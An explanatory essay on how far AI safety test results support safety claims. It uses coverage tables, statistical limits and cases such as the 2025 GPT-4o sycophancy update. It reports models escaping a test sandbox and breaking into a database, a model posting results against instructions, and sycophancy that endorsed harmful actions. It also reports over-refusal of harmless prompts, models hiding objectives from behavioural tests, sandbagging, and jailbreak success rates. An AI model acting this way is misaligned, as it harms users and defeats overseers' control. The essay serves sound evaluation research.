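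"Tested" means that evaluators looked for that harm under that condition. "Tested by proxy" means that they measured something easier and assumed the answer would be similar. For example, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* tried to estimate how much four models could help someone make a chemical weapon if the models had no safeguards. The researchers could not get versions without safeguards, so they used chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger the safety filters. GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70–75% correctly. But when the researchers rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make, GPT-4o complied with 50% and o1 with fewer than 15%. Someone who saw only the first result would have thought the two models equally dangerous.

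### A coverage table for an invented assistant

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant that answers questions about medicines, looks up customers' records and orders repeat prescriptions. It checks stock by exchanging messages with AI agents at several wholesalers, and the chain's pharmacists use it too. The chain calls it safe because it passed 6,000 test questions. An assessor asks what those questions covered and fills in this table:

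| Risk | Languages other than English | Long conversations | Tool use | Groups of agents | Vulnerable users | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a wrong dose | Proxy | Tested | Tested | Untested | Proxy | Tested |
| Helps someone plan an overdose | Proxy | Untested | Untested | Untested | Proxy | Untested |
| Reveals another customer's records | Untested | Tested | Tested | Proxy | Untested | Tested |
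| Orders the wrong medicine | Untested | Untested | Tested | Proxy | Untested | Proxy |
| Agrees that a customer should stop treatment | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

Most of the 6,000 were single questions in English, which have no column because nearly every developer tests them. The rest cover 14 of the 30 cells, seven directly and seven by proxy. For languages, the chain used software to translate its English questions, although real customers use slang and misspell the names of medicines. For vulnerable users, employees pretended to be confused or distressed. For groups of agents, the chain tested the assistant with one wholesaler's agent, but the live system exchanges messages with several.

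The chain doesn't need to fill every empty cell. If customers order by tapping a picture of the box, their language probably has little effect on which medicine arrives. The chain should start with overdoses in long conversations, because a mistake could kill someone and customers can talk to the assistant for as long as they like.

The bottom row shows a risk that nobody at the chain had considered: a customer might say he feels better and wants to stop taking his heart medicine, and the assistant might congratulate him. For the other risks, the chain had thought of the harm and tested part of it.

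Several conditions can also occur together. For example, a distressed customer may write in Polish for two hours to an assistant that has access to the ordering system. Evaluators can't test every combination, so they have to choose the ones that are both likely and dangerous. Judging how far a clean result for one combination applies to the untested ones is partly a statistical question.

### Long conversations and refusal rates

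The earlier romance-scam example comes from Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026), which makes recommendations based on the company's own experience. In a passage that Ryan quotes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic writes that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

Anthropic's remedy is to have a second AI model play the user. This model generates each message based on the previous answer, so the conversation can develop differently each time evaluators run the test. According to Business Standard, the model being tested fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

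Failing a whole conversation for one bad reply is a much stricter standard than scoring replies one at a time. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of a bad reply at each turn, independently of the others. It would score 99% on single questions but fail about 18% of 20-turn conversations (1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>). An assessor therefore shouldn't compare a failure rate per conversation with a failure rate per reply.

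Cisco attacked a group of models with single prompts and with longer conversations. Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time, and conversations succeeded 7.89% to 88.30% of the time. The two methods also ranked the models differently, so a buyer could not have used the single-prompt results to pick the model that best resists attacks over a longer conversation. Cisco sells AI security products and has an interest in finding weaknesses, but the gap is large, and its earlier study of eight other models found that conversations succeeded 2 to 10 times as often as single prompts.

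*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found a much smaller difference when it compared how often eight models refused harmful tasks in a single exchange and in a longer session with tools. The refusal rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average. Four models refused more often in the longer sessions and four less often. The comparison wasn't controlled, because the prompts and tools also differed. But it suggests that length alone may matter less than an attacker who adapts to each answer, so a long-conversation test should include such an attacker.

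Another weakness of refusal rates is that a developer can raise them by making the model refuse more of everything. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a set of safety, security and privacy tests, found that models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.836 (1 would mean identical rankings). The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Wrong refusals were most common for prompts about hate and discrimination (16.3% on average) and rare for prompts about illegal activities (3.3%).

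Anthropic recommends measuring both kinds of failure, and its *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* gives the same advice to researchers who study AI's effects on users. It also recommends that developers check AI graders against human experts. These graders make large tests practical, but they can overlook harmful details or favour longer answers. In an example from Business Standard, a grader passes a response because it includes a warning, even though it also contains the dangerous information.

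These recommendations are sensible, although Anthropic has an interest here because its own models are evaluated with such tests. A pharmacy could apply most of them cheaply. It would need a second model to simulate customers, a pharmacist to write realistic cases, and a day or two of the pharmacist's time to check the grading.

### Tools, other agents and vulnerable users

Giving a model tools can weaken its refusals. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models with scientific agents built on them. Several large increases in attack success coincided with lower refusal rates. Safety got worse in some agents that had improved at difficult science questions and in some that had declined, so a developer could not have used a science benchmark to detect the decline in safety. The paper also cautions that refusal rates don't show what the other responses contained.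 An agent that doesn't refuse might still give a useless answer.

Evaluators need to look at an agent's actions as well as its words. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through long tasks, records whether the agent did something unsafe, such as sharing restricted data or bypassing an authorisation step, and whether it refused a legitimate action. For the pharmacy, this would mean checking the order that went out rather than the assistant's summary of it.

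Evaluators can say the least about groups of agents. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, said that widening a test from a model to a system and then to several agents adds sources of variation that affect the result. "It's a mess," she said. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI under human control, said it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the tested setting. An assessor should therefore treat most multi-agent results as proxies, even when the developer has made a serious effort.

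Researchers can't ethically test a chatbot on people in a mental health crisis before they know how it behaves, so they simulate those people instead. *SimAI* (2026) used simulated vulnerable users and found that models gave harmful advice, flattered users and accepted delusional beliefs. It also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 by first giving them a long earlier conversation, which combines two columns of the table. Simulated users are still a proxy, since nobody knows how closely they match people in real distress. Some developers now report tests in this area. One Anthropic system card has separate sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and multi-turn conversations.

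Internal use is easy to miss because it begins before there is a public system card. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that versions of its models without guardrails, including an unreleased one, had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* (2026), OpenAI had also withdrawn an unreleased model from staff after the model posted benchmark results on a public website against instructions, and OpenAI appears to have disclosed this at least ten weeks later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The company says the effects were minimal. Tests finished just before public release would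 have come too late to prevent any of these incidents, so developers also need to test models before their own staff get access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on its review before internal deployment. The UK's AI Security Institute simulates internal use in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, and Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Outsiders mostly can't see internal test results, so they should mark this column "untested" unless the developer has published something specific.

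### What the official lists require

An assessor can take the first rows of the table from existing lists of risks, but each list has a narrower purpose than finding everything that could go wrong.

Every signatory to the EU Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Testing only these four is not enough, because a full assessment also begins with a search for other systemic risks. The Code also asks developers to consider how quickly people are adopting their models.

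When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it tracked a shorter list of risks under its Preparedness Framework: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It had dropped persuasion, which was on the list a year earlier. OpenAI tested GPT-5 for "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test) as a research category, its term for possible severe harms that it needs to prepare for now but doesn't yet track formally.

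On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a safety index that ranks models by how well they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with one that uses common techniques for bypassing refusals.

| List | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and other systemic risks the developer finds | Ordinary harms, such as a wrong dose, unless the developer finds them to be systemic |
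| OpenAI's tracked categories for GPT-5 | Biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Persuasion, radiological and nuclear threats, and ordinary harms |
| Artificial Analysis index | Answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones | Harm that nobody asked for, such as flattery or an agent's own unsafe actions |

Artificial Analysis introduces the index by pointing to recent incidents in which models pursued their goals persistently and caused harmful side effects. The index leaves a gap here, because a model can refuse every harmful request and still behave that way on a harmless task. Artificial Analysis calls the index a first step, which is fair.

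Developers and regulators who concentrate on severe risks have good reasons. In a statement published by Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the EU Code say that systemic risks, as the AI Act defines them, are specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Other EU laws cover many ordinary harms. Severe harms can also be impossible to reverse. Nobody can withdraw a virus that has started to spread the way a company can withdraw a rude chatbot within a day. If evaluators have only a few weeks, they should spend most of that time on harms that cannot be undone.

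This reasoning supports testing severe risks first, but not calling a product safe once those tests are complete. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If it had seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them each week, that would have been 5,000 people. That month, OpenAI found out how a behaviour outside its main risk categories could reach all its users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

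OpenAI first described what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, and gave a much fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on May 2. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. In this case the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. One added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model's memory of earlier conversations may also have made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

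OpenAI's review process had several parts:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
- Safety tests that could block a launch. Most concerned malicious users, though some covered sensitive subjects such as suicide and health.
- Hands-on sessions with experienced staff, which the company informally called "vibe checks".
- An A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's.

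For its most advanced models, OpenAI also tested for severe risks and carried out red teaming.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about a change in tone and style than about sycophancy. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but its launch process had no sycophancy test.

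The company therefore had to decide whether to act on good numbers or on a few employees' unease. It launched the update, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it measured users' approval, and OpenAI had trained the model partly on that approval. A model that flattered people would do well in both the training and the test. A larger test would have made the company more confident in the same wrong answer. An assessor should ask whether any test measures what the training was designed to increase, because a high score on such a test is little evidence about side effects.

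The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its monitoring caught the problem reasonably quickly, but only after the update had reached ChatGPT's users. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* describes the model endorsing harmful statements.

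OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it would block launches over hallucination, deception, or problems with reliability or personality, even if it had only proxy measurements or testers' impressions as evidence. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The company concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

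The company kept at least the first promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, GPT-5's system card, published a few months later, included the missing sycophancy test. This does not establish that a bad result would have stopped the launch. That promise was more important, because OpenAI had already overruled one warning when other figures looked good. An assessor should ask OpenAI what sycophancy score would block a release.

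OpenAI could have found the gap beforehand by comparing its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, with its launch tests. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but no launch test measured it. Any assessor can make the same comparison by listing everything the developer says its system should or should not do, then looking for a test of each. If the pharmacy's instructions told its assistant never to advise stopping a prescribed medicine, the assessor would have looked for a matching test and found the empty bottom row.

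Testers' unease can also point to risk areas the tests left out. If an experienced tester says that something feels wrong but can't name it, the developer should spend a few days turning that feeling into a test. This causes a short delay, and the feeling will sometimes be mistaken.

New rows can also come from what models have done. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which focuses on what is new in the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, lists a section on the model's propensity to publish harmful content in public software registries. Few assessors would have thought to include that row a few years ago.

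### Which developers test which risks

Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers in late 2025 also recorded which risks each one said it had tested for:

| Developer and model | Biological or chemical weapons | Hacking | Automating AI research | Scheming and other misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, biological only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes, mainly biological | Yes | Yes | Yes |
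| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Yes | Yes | No mention | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes, but gave no methods | Yes | No mention | No mention |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention |
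| **Number of developers** | **5 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **3 of 8** | **4 of 8** |

"No mention" doesn't prove that a company ran no tests, since it may have kept the results private. Several of these companies have released newer models, so an assessor should repeat the count for the model being assessed.

Two companies can both get a "yes" for the same risk area after testing different things. Under scheming and misalignment, Google DeepMind tested whether Gemini could act stealthily and understand its own situation, while xAI tested Grok for deception, sycophancy and persuasiveness. Both deserve a "yes", but neither company's results can substitute for the other's. Weapons testing varied too. Anthropic did no chemical tests on Sonnet 4.5, while Google DeepMind also covered radiological and nuclear threats. An assessor can avoid this confusion by splitting broad rows into narrower ones.

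### How much a "tested" cell contains

Biological and chemical risks are among those developers test most, so their reports on these risks should be relatively good. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a standard for what developers should disclose about such tests. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. For most of the tests, two of the researchers scored the reporting separately, then all three settled any disagreements. They also gave the companies a chance to object.

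Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one report, including eight that were met in full. None of the reports met the other seven. The reporting on any single test usually met far fewer criteria. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of longer questions about biological threats. Anthropic's report met no more than 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's no more than 5 of 19. STREAM came out after these reports, so the companies could not have been expected to follow it. Reed and colleagues also scored only the reporting, and a good test can have a poor write-up.

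Some of the missing details would have changed how a reader understood the results. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests that o3 was no more capable. But OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer, and this probably hid a difference between the models. When SecureBio, the organisation that created the test, asked both models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

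Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that Gemini had beaten them on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though on one test the experts had faced a harder format. The original chart showed steady progress but not that the model had caught up with experts. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers could not tell whether they tested recall or the ability to plan.

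Even well-reported benchmarks are only a proxy for the real danger. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* concludes that existing tests do not provide strong evidence that AI models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, largely because such tests can show only so much. The tests do show that the danger is plausible, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger precautions on that basis. If a developer's only evidence on biological weapons is benchmark scores, an assessor should mark the cell "proxy".

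None of the three reports specified what results would have disproved the developer's conclusion about the model's abilities. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* similarly says that companies usually don't explain why their results show that a model is safe, even though the results often look strong. The problem has continued with Claude Mythos 5.2. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Zvi agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross the company's next biology threshold, but asks what higher number would have crossed it. An assessor should ask the developer that question before marking the cell "tested".

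## Calculating what clean results show about untested cases

A run of tests without failures puts an upper limit on how often the system could fail in similar cases, but not in kinds of cases that nobody tested. The arithmetic is short, and an assessor can use it to decide whether a developer needs more tests or different ones.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a share p of conversations, and evaluators test n conversations drawn independently and at random from real use. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

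(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, meaning that if the true rate were higher, all 3,000 tests would come out clean less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular system's rate is below 0.1% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely that was before the tests.

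The bank that claimed fewer than one leak in 100,000 conversations would need about 300,000 conversations without a leak to support its claim. If it found one leak, the limit would rise from 3/n to 4.7/n, and the bank would need about 470,000 conversations. Fixing the leak and rerunning the same conversations wouldn't restore the 3/n limit, because the bank would have adjusted the system to those conversations.

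Test prompts are often less independent than they look. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that evaluators write many prompts from a few templates, so similar prompts tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts count as about 880 independent ones and the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.34%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model when the families have a large effect on the results.

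Readers also need to know what the developer counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of those were harmful. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that produce a harmful response (between 0.33% and 3.09%) but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is what matters to users.

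### Adding coverage

Let w be the share of real conversations that belong to the kinds the evaluators sampled. The overall failure rate is w times the rate in the tested part plus (1 − w) times the rate in the untested part. The rule of three limits the first rate to 3/n. Nothing limits the second, so in the worst case it is 1:

overall failure rate ≤ w(3/n) + (1 − w)

| Clean tests | Coverage w | Limit on the overall failure rate |
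|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 10.09% |
| 30,000 | 0.90 | 10.01% |
| 3,000 | 0.99 | 1.10% |

Running ten times as many tests barely changes the limit, but covering most of the missing conversations cuts it to about a ninth. Because w counts conversations, an assessor can't calculate it from the number of filled cells in a coverage table. A pharmacy that has filled half its cells may have covered 95% of its conversations or only 20%.

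It's very unlikely that every untested conversation fails, but the test results can't rule it out. Two assistants could behave identically in English even if one never fails in Polish and the other always does. Evaluators couldn't tell them apart with any number of English tests. To justify a lower maximum failure rate, they have to add an assumption that links the tested and untested conversations.

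For example, a developer might assume that the system fails at most ten times as often in the untested part as in the tested part. With 3,000 clean tests and 90% coverage, the limit becomes (0.9 + 0.1 × 10) × 0.1%, or 0.19%. More testing in English would now lower the limit further, but the limit depends on the assumed factor of ten, and the tests provide no evidence for that figure.

Sampling the missing part is usually better, and a developer that can run 27,000 more English tests can easily run 300 Polish ones. If 300 tests drawn from the untested 10% all come back clean, the overall limit falls from 10.09% to about 0.23%. This calculation uses a slightly stricter limit for each part so that the combined limit holds with 95% confidence.

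Estimating w is difficult. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The prompts in the sets resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries, so the sets do not represent ordinary use, though their designers never intended them to. Kaur could find no large public collection of real attacks, so it is unknown whether the sets represent those, and any value of w for deliberate misuse is close to a guess.

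### When the mix of uses or the model has changed

The same reasoning applies to outdated test results. Let d be the share of conversations that would have to change type to turn the tested mix of uses into the current one. In the worst case, all of them move from types where the system never fails to types where it always fails, so the failure rate can rise by up to d.

Suppose a chatbot passed all 3,000 tests when teenagers accounted for 5% of its conversations, and they now account for 40%. Then d is 0.35, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 35.1%. The new limit is extremely pessimistic. In the earlier example of the same shift, the failure rate rose by less than one percentage point.

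Good records can lower the limit. If the developer noted which 150 of the 3,000 conversations involved teenagers, it can calculate a separate limit for each group and combine them in the new proportions, which gives about 1.1%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 150 conversations with teenagers, so the most useful next step is to test more of those.

A change to the model is harder to handle because it may affect every type of conversation. If the new model passes 500 fresh tests without a failure, its failure rate is below 0.6%. This calculation excludes the old model's 3,000 clean tests. Pooling all 3,500 would lower the limit to 0.09%, but it would assume that the update made no difference.

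The developer could instead state a weaker assumption openly, such as that at most a share c of conversations used to go well and now fail. The old tests then limit the new failure rate to 0.1% + c, which improves on 0.6% only if c is below 0.5%. Rerunning a small number of the old questions can't justify such a small c. If 500 reruns are clean, they put c below 0.6%, but they also directly put the new model's failure rate below 0.6%. The developer has to justify c from knowledge of what changed. If it altered only the colour of a button, it can defend a c of zero, but after further training there is little theory to support any particular figure.

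### The chance that a flaw is still there

Failure rates suit problems that happen now and then, such as leaks and wrong doses. Other dangers are closer to yes or no, such as whether a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Bayes' rule is more useful for these because it combines how likely the flaw was beforehand with how likely the assessment was to find it if it exists.

Imagine 1,000 systems, 50 of which have a hidden flaw, so that each has a 5% chance of one. An assessment that catches the flaw 90% of the time misses 5 of the 50. If it never raises a false alarm, it also passes the 950 sound systems. Of the 955 systems with clean results, 5 have the flaw, or 0.5%. In general, with a prior chance π and a detection rate s, the chance of a flaw after a clean result is:

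π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π)

| Chance of a flaw beforehand | After a clean result, if the assessment catches 90% | After a clean result, if it catches 60% | Never tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 5% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 9.1% | 20% |

The last column matters a lot for a system with several risk areas. Suppose a system has five, each with an independent 5% chance of a hidden flaw. Its developer has clean results from 90%-sensitive tests in four of them and has never tested the fifth. The chance of at least one flaw is about 7.0%. Improving the four existing tests to catch 99% of flaws would lower it to 5.2%. Adding a test of the fifth area that catches only 60% of flaws would lower it to 4.1% if the result were clean.

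Whether 0.5% is low enough depends on the stakes. Under Kaur's decision rule, if releasing an unsafe model would be L times as bad as delaying a safe one, the odds of a flaw at release should be no higher than 1 to L. If L is 100 and the prior is 5%, a clean result from the 90% assessment meets this limit, with odds of 1 to 190, but one from the 60% assessment leaves the odds too high, at about 1 to 48.

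Evaluators also need evidence for the detection rate, which they can get by running the assessment on models that they know have the flaw, for instance because they trained it in deliberately. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Even a reported rate can be imprecise. If an assessment catches 18 of 20 planted flaws, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. At 68%, a clean result leaves a 1.6% chance of a flaw, three times the chance at 90%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones.

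Repeating an assessment helps only if the second can catch what the first missed. If a system has a 5% chance of having a flaw and an assessment would catch it 60% of the time, one clean result lowers that chance to 2.1%. A second clean result from an independent assessment that is equally likely to catch the flaw lowers it to 0.8%. If both assessments rely on similar prompts and overlook the same flaws, the chance stays at 2.1%.

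The 5% prior is also a judgement, and nobody has a large record of past systems to estimate it from. Two assessors who disagree about it can at least do the calculation with both figures and see whether their verdicts differ.

### How much a red team can prove

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, applied this kind of calculation to eight widely used test suites and found them large enough to detect common harms but far too small to detect rare ones. This conclusion is more favourable to the suites than much of the recent criticism. The table gives the chance that a model with a given harm rate would pass with no failures.

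| True harm rate | 520 prompts (AdvBench) | 2,100 prompts (the largest suite) | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

A clean AdvBench run is therefore good evidence that a model does harm in fewer than 1% of such cases. But a model that does harm in 1 of 10,000 cases would almost certainly pass as well. A larger suite helps only up to a point. Developers often want to claim that a new model is twice as safe as an old one. Kaur calculates that if the old model's rate of harm is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not double the odds that the new model's rate is half the old one rather than the same. Kaur recommends that developers facing such a rare harm admit that clean results cannot settle the matter and name the other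 evidence they rely on.

Kaur finds that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. A model with a 1% harm rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts on average, and one with half that rate would fail about two or three times, so both a clean run and a single failure point towards the safer model. But a developer can't use the comparison to dismiss a serious failure, because even one proves that the model can produce the harmful output.

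Counting prompts makes little sense for a skilled human attacker, because a hundred attempts that each build on the last answer amount to one trial. That trial can still be strong evidence. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much against a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign would also break 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by only a third.

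For this reason, the attack success rate that many red teams report is hard to interpret on its own. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such rates count as measurements of safety, and notes that Anthropic has described red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can lead to quantitative tests. Red teams are still very good at finding problems, but their clean results are harder to use because few developers publish the figures needed to weigh them. In nine public documents from developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials.

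### Results that do not join up

A safety claim often combines several studies. For example, a developer tests the model, a customer tests its staff's review process, and someone multiplies the two results. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) shows how the combined result can be wrong even when each study is sound.

Reynolds uses the word *projectibility* for whether evidence about observed cases justifies a particular conclusion about unobserved ones. The idea comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who noticed that any set of observations fits more than one generalisation. For example, a model that has refused every dangerous request in a test may refuse dangerous requests in general, or only those worded like the ones in the test. A thousand more questions from the same templates would not show which, because the model would refuse them in either case. Calling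 a benchmark projectible therefore makes sense only if we say what it is being used to predict.

Reynolds checks whether two studies connect by comparing five things: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured, and the period, which includes the system version. Any mismatch needs its own evidence. Outdated evidence causes a mismatch in the period or the object, and narrow evidence causes one in the population, conditions or outcome.

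In one of Reynolds's examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. Separately, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own texts. These results don't show that the reviewed memos are reliable, because the first study didn't test searching and the second counted only invented citations. If the product fails to find a controlling case in 20% of requests, a fifth of the memos would be seriously wrong even though both results are accurate.

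Something similar has happened with commercial legal research tools. Reynolds describes how vendors advertised them as free of hallucinations because they drew on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues later tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that both companies' tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

A mismatch is fairly easy to spot once someone writes out the five entries. Studies can also match on all five and still mislead, as these invented figures show. Reviewers check drafts from two systems and catch 90% of all the defects:

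| | Defective drafts per 1,000 | Caught by reviewers | Left after review | Left, if reviewers caught 90% from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System with the lower benchmark score | 100 | 98 | 2 | 10 |
| System with the higher benchmark score | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

The weaker system mostly invents citations, which reviewers notice, while the stronger one mostly leaves out an important case, which they often miss. Someone who applied the average catch rate to both would pick the system that leaves five times as many defects after review. Evaluators can find this problem only if they recorded which system produced each defect.

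Reynolds acknowledges that existing theories of measurement can already accommodate this principle, and the main worked case is hypothetical. The checklist is still useful because different organisations usually run the studies, and none of them sees the whole chain. The simplest remedy is often to gather direct evidence about the work that matters. If the law firm samples its own requests and checks the final memos, it no longer needs the benchmark score.

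### The audit gap

Some safety claims are about what goes on inside a model, such as the claim that it has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests cannot verify such claims, however well testers run them. A model that hides an objective throughout a test produces the same record as one that has no such objective.

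Seth and Sankarapu are right that behavioural tests can't prove the absence of a perfectly concealed flaw. The tests would never detect such a flaw, so by Bayes' rule a clean result doesn't change the probability that it exists. If concealment is imperfect and testing would reveal the flaw half the time, a clean result lowers a 5% chance of a flaw to 2.6%.

They accept that behavioural tests work well for many other claims, including limits on bias and evidence that a model *has* a capability. Problems arise when official rules expect evidence of properties that outsiders cannot check. The *audit gap* is their term for the difference between the access to a model that a rule's accepted evidence assumes and the access that independent verifiers have. An assurance is *fragile*, though the claim may still be true, if no independent party can reproduce the check or if the evidence is of the wrong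 kind to support the claim.

Seth and Sankarapu rated 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. None of their seven main cases fully matched its requirements to the access verifiers have. Singapore's AI Verify scheme came closest, since verifiers can check many of its claims from a system's behaviour. The ratings involve judgement, and the researchers checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text.

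Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is to let verifiers look inside the model. In one study they cite, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Results like these justify trials, but Seth and Sankarapu concede that the methods are immature and that developers could train models to satisfy the classifiers. They propose combining three kinds of internal evidence to make it harder for a developer to game them all. If trials fail, they would prefer that governments ask developers to support narrower claims.

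Auditors with deeper access still need good coverage. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a type of audit that could expose cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice, but lists "problems in unsampled systems or processes" among the things that audit would miss.

### Attackers do not sample at random

The rule of three assumes that tests and real use are random draws from the same mix of conversations, but an attacker doesn't draw at random. Suppose 1 in 10,000 phrasings of a dangerous request gets past a model's safeguards. Evaluators who try 3,000 random phrasings have a 74% chance of seeing no failures. An attacker who uses a program to try 30,000 has a 95% chance of finding one that works. Once the attacker posts it online, others can copy it and succeed nearly every time.

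In the earlier notation, attackers can push d close to 1 for the requests that matter most, which makes the limit useless. For safeguards, it is more informative to report how much skill, time and money a red team used, and whether it got through, than to report a failure rate over random prompts.

### Models that recognise tests

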